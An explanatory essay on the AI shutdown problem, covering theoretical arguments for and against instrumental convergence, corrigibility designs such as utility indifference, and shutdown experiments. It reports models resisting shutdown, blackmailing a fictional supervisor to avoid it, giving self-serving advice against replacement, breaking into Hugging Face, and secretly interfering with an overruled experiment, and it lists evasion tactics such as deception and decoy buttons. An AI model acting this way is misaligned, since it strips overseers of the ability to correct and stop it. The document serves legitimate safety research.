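The usual argument for expecting resistance is that an AI system can't achieve its goal once it is switched off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Stuart Russell later gave it its best-known form, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't fear death, but it has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that proves theorems or makes paperclips has the same reason.

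The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets the argument out roughly like this:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running.
2. Agents with a wide range of goals will therefore tend to keep themselves running.
3. They will therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

The original claims were more cautious than some later versions. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises Omohundro's "drives" as tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Bostrom as writing that agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would still care about it "to some degree". An agent that cares only a little about survival may not resist shutdown strongly.

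Thorstad's first objection is that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI may have many goals too. If the coffee robot also wants to respect people's wishes, staying on against their wishes helps with one goal and harms the other. People can't predict what it will do just from the fact that it has to be working to fetch coffee. They would have to know everything it values and how strongly.

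He also thinks the conclusion is too weak to support a fear of existential catastrophe. That fear is justified only if agents would avoid shutdown in the particular situations where continuing to run would cause such a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would make many goals harder to achieve. A robot whose goal is to make coffee for people, for example, could not achieve it if no people were left. The argument therefore has to go far beyond Russell's remark about coffee and assume either that the agent gives no weight to human welfare or that its other goals can outweigh the loss of humanity's future.

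Pessimists defend the stronger assumption by arguing that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong, but a system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned without being dangerous, and he thinks the known failures fall far short of supporting the argument. In one, an agent earned reward for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Both agents were very simple systems. Thorstad also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

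That refusal is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does in a real situation. The models that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong. Still, Thorstad is right that a faulty goal need not be murderous, and people who expect a catastrophe have to show that the faults will be large enough to cause one.

His focus on catastrophes may set the bar too high, though. Operators usually want to switch a system off when they find a fault, long before anyone can tell whether it would lead to a catastrophe. A system that resisted then would keep the fault, which might do much more damage later.

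### Agents with random goals

Defenders of instrumental convergence often say it applies even if nobody knows anything about an agent's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow tests this claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies her desires. An observer has no reason to expect a higher number for one world than for another, and knowing some of the numbers doesn't help predict the rest.

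In a single decision between any two acts, such as accepting shutdown and preventing it, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Reversing all her desires would reverse her preference, and the reversed desires are just as probable as the originals. Gallow concludes that random desires give no general bias towards survival, or towards acquiring resources or technology.

When Sia faces a series of decisions, random desires make her more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose somebody offers her ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all nine others. If nothing distinguishes the prizes beforehand, the chance of that is one in ten, so she has a 90% chance of waiting. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, and one towards keeping the desires she already has.

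The bias towards later choices does not seem to rescue the original argument, because it can favour risking death even though an agent that is off makes no more choices. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so with random desires she is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

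The example is artificial, because survival normally leaves an agent with more options than death does. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) uses this fact to defend instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent that no longer exists has only one prospect, whatever happens without it. An agent that survives can usually get the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options. It then cannot do worse by surviving and may do better, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival. If survival would let it improve its prospects whatever its goals were, it will almost certainly choose survival and will accept at least a small risk to survive.

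Gallow and Tarsney reach different results partly because they treat doing nothing differently. Tarsney assumes that an agent can get the same outcomes by doing nothing as by being switched off. Gallow allows his hypothetical agent, Sia, to care about any difference between the two, so it might prefer being off. Tarsney's assumption seems more realistic for an AI trained to do a job, since few jobs would teach a system to prefer being off unless its developers deliberately trained it to.

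But Tarsney's result compares survival with death when the agent gives up nothing to survive. Resistance takes time and resources, and it may fail. Once an agent has to give something up to survive, his method often cannot determine which choice is more likely. He expects instrumental convergence to predict most about agents with a good chance of almost absolute power, and relatively little about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can get that much power and seeking it is risky.

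Gallow's more reassuring result also has limits. Tarsney points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. The bias towards keeping one's desires also matters for shutdown, because developers often switch a system off to change it, and Gallow accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let them. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

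Neither calculation gives the probability that a real system will resist. Developers work hard to shape what their systems pursue, so the goals of real systems are not random, even if they are not exactly what the developers wanted.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley considers an agent that prefers either continuing or shutting down, without assuming that its goals are random. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press, and its choice affects only how likely a press is. Thornley proves that under six conditions, an agent that prefers to continue will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers shutdown will reliably try to cause it.

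Suppose that shutdown is worth 4 to the agent and continuing is worth 10. The table shows the average value of each option.

| Option | Chance of shutdown | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| Prevent pressing | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 |
| Press the button | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 |

The agent prevents the button from being pressed unless preventing it costs the agent more than 2.4, the difference between 9.4 and 7. The theorem requires only an order of preference, not numerical values, and does not include costs.

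Five of the six conditions are fairly unremarkable. The agent thinks at least one step ahead, and would hardly be useful if it could not. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available, and it does not mind exchanging one prospect for another that it likes equally.

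The controversial condition is that the agent is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tampered with the button. It can still care a great deal about whether somebody presses the button. Most people are not indifferent to cheating in this way. Someone who wants to win at cards, for example, may still prefer an honest win to a dishonest one.

One way around the theorem would be to build an agent that does not care whether it continues, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that it would be hard to make such an agent useful. A research agent, for example, might discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long run with three facts each, it must therefore prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with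 three. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent about at most six. In at least 30 pairs, then, it has a preference about when it shuts down, and so a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

This result assumes that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Some proposed designs for corrigible systems drop that assumption.

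The loss from interfering might also deter an agent, as a loss above 2.4 would in the example, but Thornley's third theorem shows why this is unreliable. A useful agent has to be patient enough to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose the research agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If people plan to switch it off tonight, it will give up today's 50 facts and spend the day preventing the shutdown, as long as this lets it discover 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. Developers could make an agent less patient, but it would also become less useful.

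The most natural remedy is to train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. In the example, a penalty of 3 would be enough, because preventing the press would then be worth 6.4, less than the 7 for leaving the button alone. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident in such an aversion, for two reasons.

Developers can penalise an agent for blocking access to its shutdown button, but this training might be too narrow. The agent could still mislead people about what it is doing, make threats, build a decoy button, or create a version of itself that ignores the real one. Training against each tactic in turn may produce an agent that avoids only those tactics.

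The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose that after training, the agent finds an opportunity that makes continuing worth 20 instead of 10. Leaving the button alone is now worth 12, and preventing the press is worth 18.4, or 15.4 after the penalty. Preventing the press is therefore the better option even with the penalty, so the aversion that kept the agent honest in training no longer does.

### What changes when people ask an agent to stop

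Thorstad thinks Thornley's model leaves out the most important event, a person asking the agent to shut down. He gives the example of walking his dog, who picks up something disgusting and would rather eat it than drop it. Once Thorstad tells him to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. Thornley's theorem describes an agent's preferences when no one has given a command, but an emergency shutdown would depend on its preferences after hearing one.

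An urgent request to stop gives the agent reason to think that continuing could lead to something terrible. Suppose the request lowers the agent's estimate of the value of continuing from 10 to 1, while shutdown is still worth 4. Preventing the button from being pressed is then worth 1.3, leaving it alone 2.5, and pressing it 3.7. The agent therefore presses the button to shut itself down, although it still satisfies every condition of Thornley's theorem.

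A request can also change what the agent thinks of manipulation itself. An agent that respects people's wishes may see nothing wrong with moving a button nobody is using, but may object to moving it just after someone has asked to press it. Such an agent does not meet Thornley's controversial condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Both replies depend on the agent caring at least somewhat about what people want. If it does not, a request can make resistance more attractive. With the original values of 4 and 10, suppose the agent learns from the request only that the probability of a press has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. Leaving the button alone is now worth 5.2, while preventing the press is still worth 9.4 if the agent can keep the risk at 0.1. The agent would now give up as much as 4.2 in value to prevent the press, compared with 2.4 before the request.

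Thorstad acknowledges that his reply depends on this assumption. But he argues that defenders of the shutdown problem must defend the opposite assumption, that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them even after an emphatic warning. He says an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that would cause an existential catastrophe after people have begged it to stop. He compares the first kind to his dog, which does not always obey him but will not eat him. The comparison may be too comforting, since people have bred dogs to live with them for thousands of years and a dog has little prospect of overpowering its owner.

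An agent that cares about people could also resist being switched off if it thinks it knows something they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can lead an AI to avoid shutdown even when it and a rational human have exactly the same interests.

### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem

Another line of work tries to show that resistance is likely by counting the goals that would lead to it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, models an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. The agent can never leave the shutdown state, whereas staying on leads to many other states. For most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the best policy avoids shutdown.

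*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended this result from optimal agents to a broad class of less capable ones. But developers choose rewards that train a system to do what they want, which rules out most of the possible goals.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the goals that fit the training, meaning the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. Several very different goals can fit the same training. In the game where the coin always lay in the same place, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" did.

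They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where it cannot reach any state it saw in training. Training does not constrain the rewards of these new states. Suppose that one of the possible goals gives shutdown a reward of 5 and four other states a reward of 0. The agent shuts down. Swapping the reward for shutdown with that of one of the other states produces a goal that fits the training just as well, but the agent now stays on to collect the 5. There are four such swaps, so for one goal that favours shutdown there are four that do not.

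In general, if the agent can reach *n* states that it can visit again and again, then at least this share of the goals leads it to avoid shutdown:

n / (n + 1)

The share is 80% with four states and 99% with 99 states. The exchange always works if the agent gives enough weight to the future, because it can collect the reward of a state it revisits many times but the reward for shutdown only once.

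Krakovna and Kramar turn this share of goals into a probability by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits the training. Thorstad considers this implausible. Someone who comes across another person's unattended pet albino snake, having never seen one before, could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that they will walk away, because they have learned from other situations that stealing and cruelty are wrong. Trained AI systems also generalise. They learn to represent features such as theft and danger, and a model that will not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. It may similarly have learned that it should honour an urgent and well-explained request to shut down.

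This is a strong objection to treating *n*/(*n* + 1) as a forecast. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random choice of a goal among the simplifying assumptions they want future work to relax or test. The list also includes the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all and that the new situation is cut off from everything the agent saw in training.

Thorstad also objects to Turner's original way of counting. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same mathematics implies that most agents will go there. Either developers can solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. Krakovna and Kramar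 count goals in a similar way, so their result seems to have the same weakness.

Generalisation can also go wrong, as it did when the coin-playing system generalised from the wrong feature. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, that a system with the wrong goals might behave well only while it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its record of good behaviour would then be poor evidence of how it would respond to a shutdown request in deployment. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that adding more could make systems safer.

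The theorem is most useful as a warning that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals, including some that favour resisting shutdown. Experiments are needed to estimate how likely a system is to learn one of those goals. Thorstad accepts that some current models already resist shutdown in some tests, but denies that we can learn much about catastrophes from those tests.

### Obstacles that need no resistance

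Even a system that never resists can be hard to switch off. Developers often run many copies of a model at once, sometimes on other companies' machines. If 10,000 copies are running and each shutdown order has a 99% chance of working, about 100 copies will still be running afterwards. That hardly matters if the copies do harmless office work, but it could matter a great deal if any one of them can cause the damage that people are trying to stop.

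Economic dependence on an AI system makes it harder to decide to switch it off. Tarsney expects agents that carry out complex plans by themselves to be enormously valuable, because they can replace human labour. The more work a company gives them, the more it loses by turning them off. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $1 billion, and a suspected fault could do $50 billion of damage. If the company compares only the expected losses, it will keep the system running unless it thinks the chance of that damage is above 2%. If other people would bear nine-tenths of the damage, its threshold rises to 20%. A hospital or power company may also have no safe way to stop using the system at once, even if its managers are convinced of the danger.

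Operators may also not notice that they need to act. Thorstad accepts that faulty goals can be hard to detect, and OpenAI took days to realise that its models had broken into Hugging Face. If an agent works much faster than people, it could do serious harm before anyone looks at its logs.

Slow detection also makes Thorstad's argument about requests less reassuring. An agent might obey every sincere request to stop, but someone has to notice the problem and make the request in time.

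## What shutdown experiments have found

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models let people switch them off. Several leading models from that year usually kept working when shutdown would have interrupted a task. Clearer instructions prevented most of these cases. In tests from October 2026, newer models nearly always stopped when they could check that the order was genuine, although none obeyed every time.

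### The mathematics test

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, released the best-known study in 2025 and published it in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen leading models worked through a list of mathematics problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the researchers told the models that the next request would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

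Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should shut down even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when they said shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

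*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the study ran more than 100,000 trials and found a peak interference rate of 97%, despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, so the higher figure presumably comes from another version of the prompt. Palisade also tested a robot in December 2025 and again saw some resistance, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026).

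### Self-preservation or confused priorities

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In a similar test in 2025, they made it clear that shutdown came first and told the models how to comply. Thorstad reports that this eliminated resistance in all three models they tested. Resistance stayed at zero when they said that the model was about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable one. They did not test Grok 4, which had been the hardest to stop.

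The models may have resisted shutdown to preserve themselves, in which case the mathematics problems were incidental. Or they may have been confused about whether finishing the problems or accepting shutdown took priority. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by asking a model to shut down after it has finished its work. The two instructions then no longer conflict, so a confused model should comply, while a model trying to preserve itself would still have a reason to resist. The DeepMind researchers also tried this, and all three models complied every time.

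This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models. Schlatter and colleagues do not claim the models have one. In the title of their published paper, they attribute the behavior to "incomplete tasks".

But the theory that predicts resistance to shutdown does not require a survival drive. Russell's coffee robot resists shutdown because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, and a model that resists so that it can finish its math problems is doing much the same thing. The DeepMind result shows that a few sentences in a prompt could override the tendency. That is reassuring if the operator foresees the conflict and writes those sentences, but less so if the model acquired the goal in training, because the operator may not know that the goal exists.

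### The blackmail experiment

In an experiment published in 2025 by the Anthropic researcher Aengus Lynch and colleagues, a model could learn from a company's fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from several other developers also used blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate of any Claude model, at 96%.

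Confusion about priorities explains the blackmail less well, since nobody had asked for it. Most models still blackmailed the supervisor in a version where they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have the same aims. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that shutting them down must be a mistake because they had served the company well. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including bad reasoning and doubts about the set-up.

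The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. Few real assistants will learn both that they are about to be shut down and that their supervisor is having an affair, and a model may treat such a neat plot as fiction to complete. Anthropic later withheld the full results of the test for Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from late 2025, because the model often remarked that it was being tested. In its report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real extreme situation.

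This objection means that the experiments could either overstate or understate the risk. A model that recognises a test might blackmail a fictional supervisor but not a real one, or it might behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an AI agent put pressure on a person, although its shutdown was not at stake. The agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

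### Whether newer models resist less

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 ever blackmails anyone in the blackmail test. In explaining how it achieved this, Anthropic says that nearly all of its safety training at the time of Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools, and that this did not prepare the model to act as an agent.

Anthropic first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in situations very like the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic then got the same improvement with much less data, using conversations in which the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations hardly resembled the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

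The perfect scores are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they look. After training on artificial situations of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from those in its training. Haiku 4.5's score may also reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested.

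In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler form of resistance. They showed each model the test scores of two AI systems, one that a company already used and a proposed replacement that was better on average, and asked whether the company should switch. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the replacement, with the same scores both times. The researchers counted a model as biased if it advised against the switch in the first role and for it in the second.

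Of the 23 models, 13 showed this bias in more than 40% of cases. When the models were the system in use, they often invented drawbacks of switching that they dismissed when they were the replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%. Newer models did not always have lower rates than older ones. The rate was 20% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for GPT-5.2. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate fell from 77% to 32% when the researchers told it to accept replacement.

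A model might give inconsistent answers because it is playing its assigned role, much as a lawyer argues differently for different clients. But Migliarini and colleagues found that answers given in the role of the replacement mostly agreed with a neutral judge, so the distortion came mainly from the role of the system defending its place. Giving an employer self-serving advice is still very different from refusing to shut down. A low score is also not always a good sign, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with worse results in a more realistic version of the experiment.

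Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of newer models in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted an order to stop into records of AI agents working on programming tasks and noted what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature to confirm that it came from the authorised operator. Seven models each faced six kinds of order at different points in 150 tasks, for 63,000 trials in total.

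Models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on the third, Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of difficult command-line work. The table gives the Terminal-Bench 2 results. Its second column of figures comes from a smaller run in which the order to stop was plain text and the models could not check who had sent it. For the last column, the researchers hid an order to stop in a file or database result that the model read during its task, and the model should have ignored it.

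| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped by a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

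Some of what looks like resistance is therefore caution about who sent the order. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned orders but obeyed all the signed ones, and it almost never obeyed an order planted in a file. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most unsigned orders, but it also usually stopped when someone planted an order in a file.

Some models confirmed that an order was genuine and carried on anyway, so caution does not explain every case. They often gave reasons related to the work. After reading a budget warning that included an order to stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Models were least likely to carry on when told that somebody had cancelled the task. These findings fit the explanation based on unfinished tasks better than a wish to survive, although the reasons a model gives may not be the real cause of what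 it does.

Biyani and colleagues built one set of tests from real developers' conversations, so it is less of a concern that the models may have recognized they were being tested. AI judges rated these conversations about as likely to be tests as genuine transcripts. Qwen failed to stop in 6.1% of these trials, Kimi and DeepSeek in just under 2%, and the other four models always stopped.

Resistance to shutdown has probably become rarer in the leading companies' models. Grok is the clearest example. Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 72% of runs in which it was told to allow it, while Grok 4.6 ignored at most 0.4% of signed orders. The tests differ too much to show how large the improvement is, because a model had to act to prevent its shutdown in the mathematics test but only had to obey in the newer one.

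Accepting human control also involves more than obeying orders to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol has one of the best records in the table, but it was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed signed orders, but Lynch and colleagues also tested it in a simulated AI laboratory where the project leader had overruled its objections to an experiment. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Of the other eleven models, one interfered secretly once and the rest never did. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by using Gemini itself, so these figures do not show how often such interference would happen in ordinary use.

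### Resistance as a side effect of training

Developers could also make a model resist shutdown by accident. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for small sets of ordinary-looking training examples that change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. Resistance to shutdown was one of the eight behaviours they tried to produce. They tested for it with scenarios such as telling a model that its operators were about to delete or replace it, and counted pleading, bargaining and requests for a backup copy as resistance.

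In a follow-up, the researchers tested 540 of these datasets for 18 behaviours. Resistance to shutdown was the most common side effect. It appeared with 71% of the datasets, most of which the researchers had designed to produce something else. Ordinary training data also had some effect, but they counted a dataset only if its effect was clearly larger. The cause is often hard to see in the data. When 21 machine learning researchers read some of the datasets and guessed what each would do, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

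These results are easy to overstate because the model had only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and only had to reply to a single message. Ye and colleagues also offer a milder explanation for why this side effect is so common. Before the further training, the model often answered questions about its shutdown with a stock disclaimer, and the training may have made it more willing to discuss the subject. The study shows that what a model says about shutdown can change without anyone intending it, but it did not test whether an agent's actions change as easily.

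### From tests to catastrophes

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and he does not expect critics to dispute that some future models will too. He objects to inferring from this that future systems will resist shutdown when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons, all directed at the study by Schlatter and colleagues, which he considers the most comprehensive.

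One criticism is that the study covers a single task, and a single study is a poor basis for a broad conclusion. This was fair for the evidence from 2025, but it is weaker now that Biyani and colleagues have found some disobedience across three sets of tasks. Thorstad also points out that most of the resistance came from one model out of thirteen, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually unsafe. In the newer tests no model obeyed every time, but the models again differed widely. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* takes such differences as a sign that resistance comes from particular training choices and is not inherent in language models.

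His third reason is that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the DeepMind follow-up. The signed orders had a similar effect in 2026, though a few models did not follow even those.

Thorstad's remaining reason is the strongest, and no later experiment has refuted it. The models in the mathematics test could not cause significant harm by continuing, so a model that finished its problems after a warning may have judged, correctly, that stopping mattered little. It might behave quite differently if people told it that millions of lives were at risk.

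The reply is that waiting for better evidence would be dangerous. A fully realistic test would need a system that could cause a catastrophe, and if that system resisted, the result would come too late to be useful. Lynch and colleagues treat their findings as early warning signs, which developers should study and correct before they give agents more authority. This is a good reason to act before there is proof, especially where the precautions are easy to take. It does not make resistance in a catastrophe any more likely, so it cannot by itself justify very burdensome measures.

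Biyani and colleagues tested only whether an agent obeys a shutdown order it has already received, so an agent that talked its operator out of giving the order would have scored perfectly. They propose letting agents influence whether the operator gives the order, and repeating the tests on models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

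## Corrigibility: designing systems that accept correction

In recent tests, leading models nearly always stopped when they received a genuine order to do so. These results do not show what a more capable system with faulty goals would do. Since 2015, researchers have looked for designs that would make even such a system accept correction, and that let people check beforehand why it would. Each design so far fails in some known case or relies on assumptions that may not hold for real systems.

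### Definitions and hard cases

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. It has to meet at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
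4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Thornley, who proved that agents with ordinary preferences tend to interfere with their off switches, works on a narrower problem. As Thorstad summarises it, the task is to design an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button.
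2. It does not try to prevent or cause a press.
3. Otherwise, it pursues its goals competently.

A system can satisfy one of the two lists but not the other. For example, a factory control system might always stop when an operator presses the button, yet do nothing when it notices that the wire to the button is corroding. It has not tried to prevent a press, so for now it meets all of Thornley's conditions, but it fails the other list's requirement to repair safety measures or report the damage. This failure could be very serious, because the operators would discover it only when they needed the button. Thornley accepts that corrigibility requires more than his conditions and deliberately sets the rest aside. A duty to maintain the switch also needs a limit. Soares and colleagues point out that a system told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else might waste enormous resources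 repeatedly checking the switch.

A system whose goal is to be shut down, and which presses its own shutdown button as soon as it starts, does not clearly break any of the four conditions unless it deceives someone in the process. But it fails two of Thornley's conditions, because it causes the button to be pressed and does no work. His ban on causing the button to be pressed may be too strict. If a system detects that it is about to do something disastrous, most people would want it to urge its operators to switch it off. Thorstad drops the ban from his own version of the problem for this reason.

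The hardest case is a thief who orders a security system to stop so he can rob the building. Under Thornley's conditions, the system has to shut down no matter who presses the button. Soares and colleagues' definition refers only to the programmers, so it lets the system ignore the thief. That seems better, but the system then has to judge who is entitled to give orders, and a system with bad goals could use that discretion to dismiss its real operators as impostors. Digital signatures reduce the need for judgement, but a signature shows only that someone has the key, which the thief may have stolen.

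### Utility indifference

Penalising an agent for interfering with its off switch does not remove its reason to interfere. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no such reason. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster whose design burns the bread.

Developers could make shutdown more attractive to an agent. In the earlier example, continuing was worth 10 to the agent and shutdown was worth 4, so it had a reason to protect itself. Raising the value of shutdown to 15 would instead give it a reason to get itself switched off. This can also be dangerous, because an agent that cannot press its own shutdown button might do something harmful to make people press it. Only a value of 10 removes both incentives, and the right value changes whenever the value of continuing changes.

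Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 paper, proposed a method called *utility indifference*, which adjusts the value automatically. The agent receives compensation for being shut down, and the compensation always equals what it loses:

Value if nobody presses the button = N

Value if somebody presses it = S + f

f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)

*N* measures how well the agent does its normal work, and *S* measures how well it shuts down. The compensation *f* is a term in the quantity that the agent maximises, not money. In the example it is 10 − 4 = 6. If the agent finds an opportunity that raises the value of continuing to 20, the compensation rises to 16, and the agent still gains nothing by interfering with the button. A fixed penalty for interfering would have failed at that point.

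Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it will not give up any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely. Until somebody presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if it were convinced that nobody ever will.

This is also where the method fails. Suppose the agent is writing software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines respond to the shutdown button would lower its utility by 0.01 in normal work, and leaving this out would lower its utility by 1,000 in any later shutdown. The compensation rises to cover the 1,000, so the agent gains 0.01 overall by leaving it out. It will therefore build machines that the button cannot stop, even for a slight gain in convenience. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists as one of the method's aims that the AI should want to keep its switch working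 even when it can modify itself, and this version does not achieve that.

The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever things go badly, so that people will press the button. And if people would switch the agent off after what it considers good news, it has a reason to change those people.

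Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the unstoppable machines, because the method's compensation for the damage is exactly what makes the agent ignore it. They concluded that no satisfactory solution existed. They also pointed out that even defining a safe shutdown is hard. An agent controlling a crane, for example, could drop the load on somebody if it stopped at once.

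Later work has made some progress. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a modified agent that is meant to satisfy six such conditions, including that its successors can also be shut down. But the argument relies on the assumption that the agent's normal rewards give it no explicit incentive to manipulate the button, and some of the properties hold only with high likelihood. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still describes the design of corrigible agents as an open problem.

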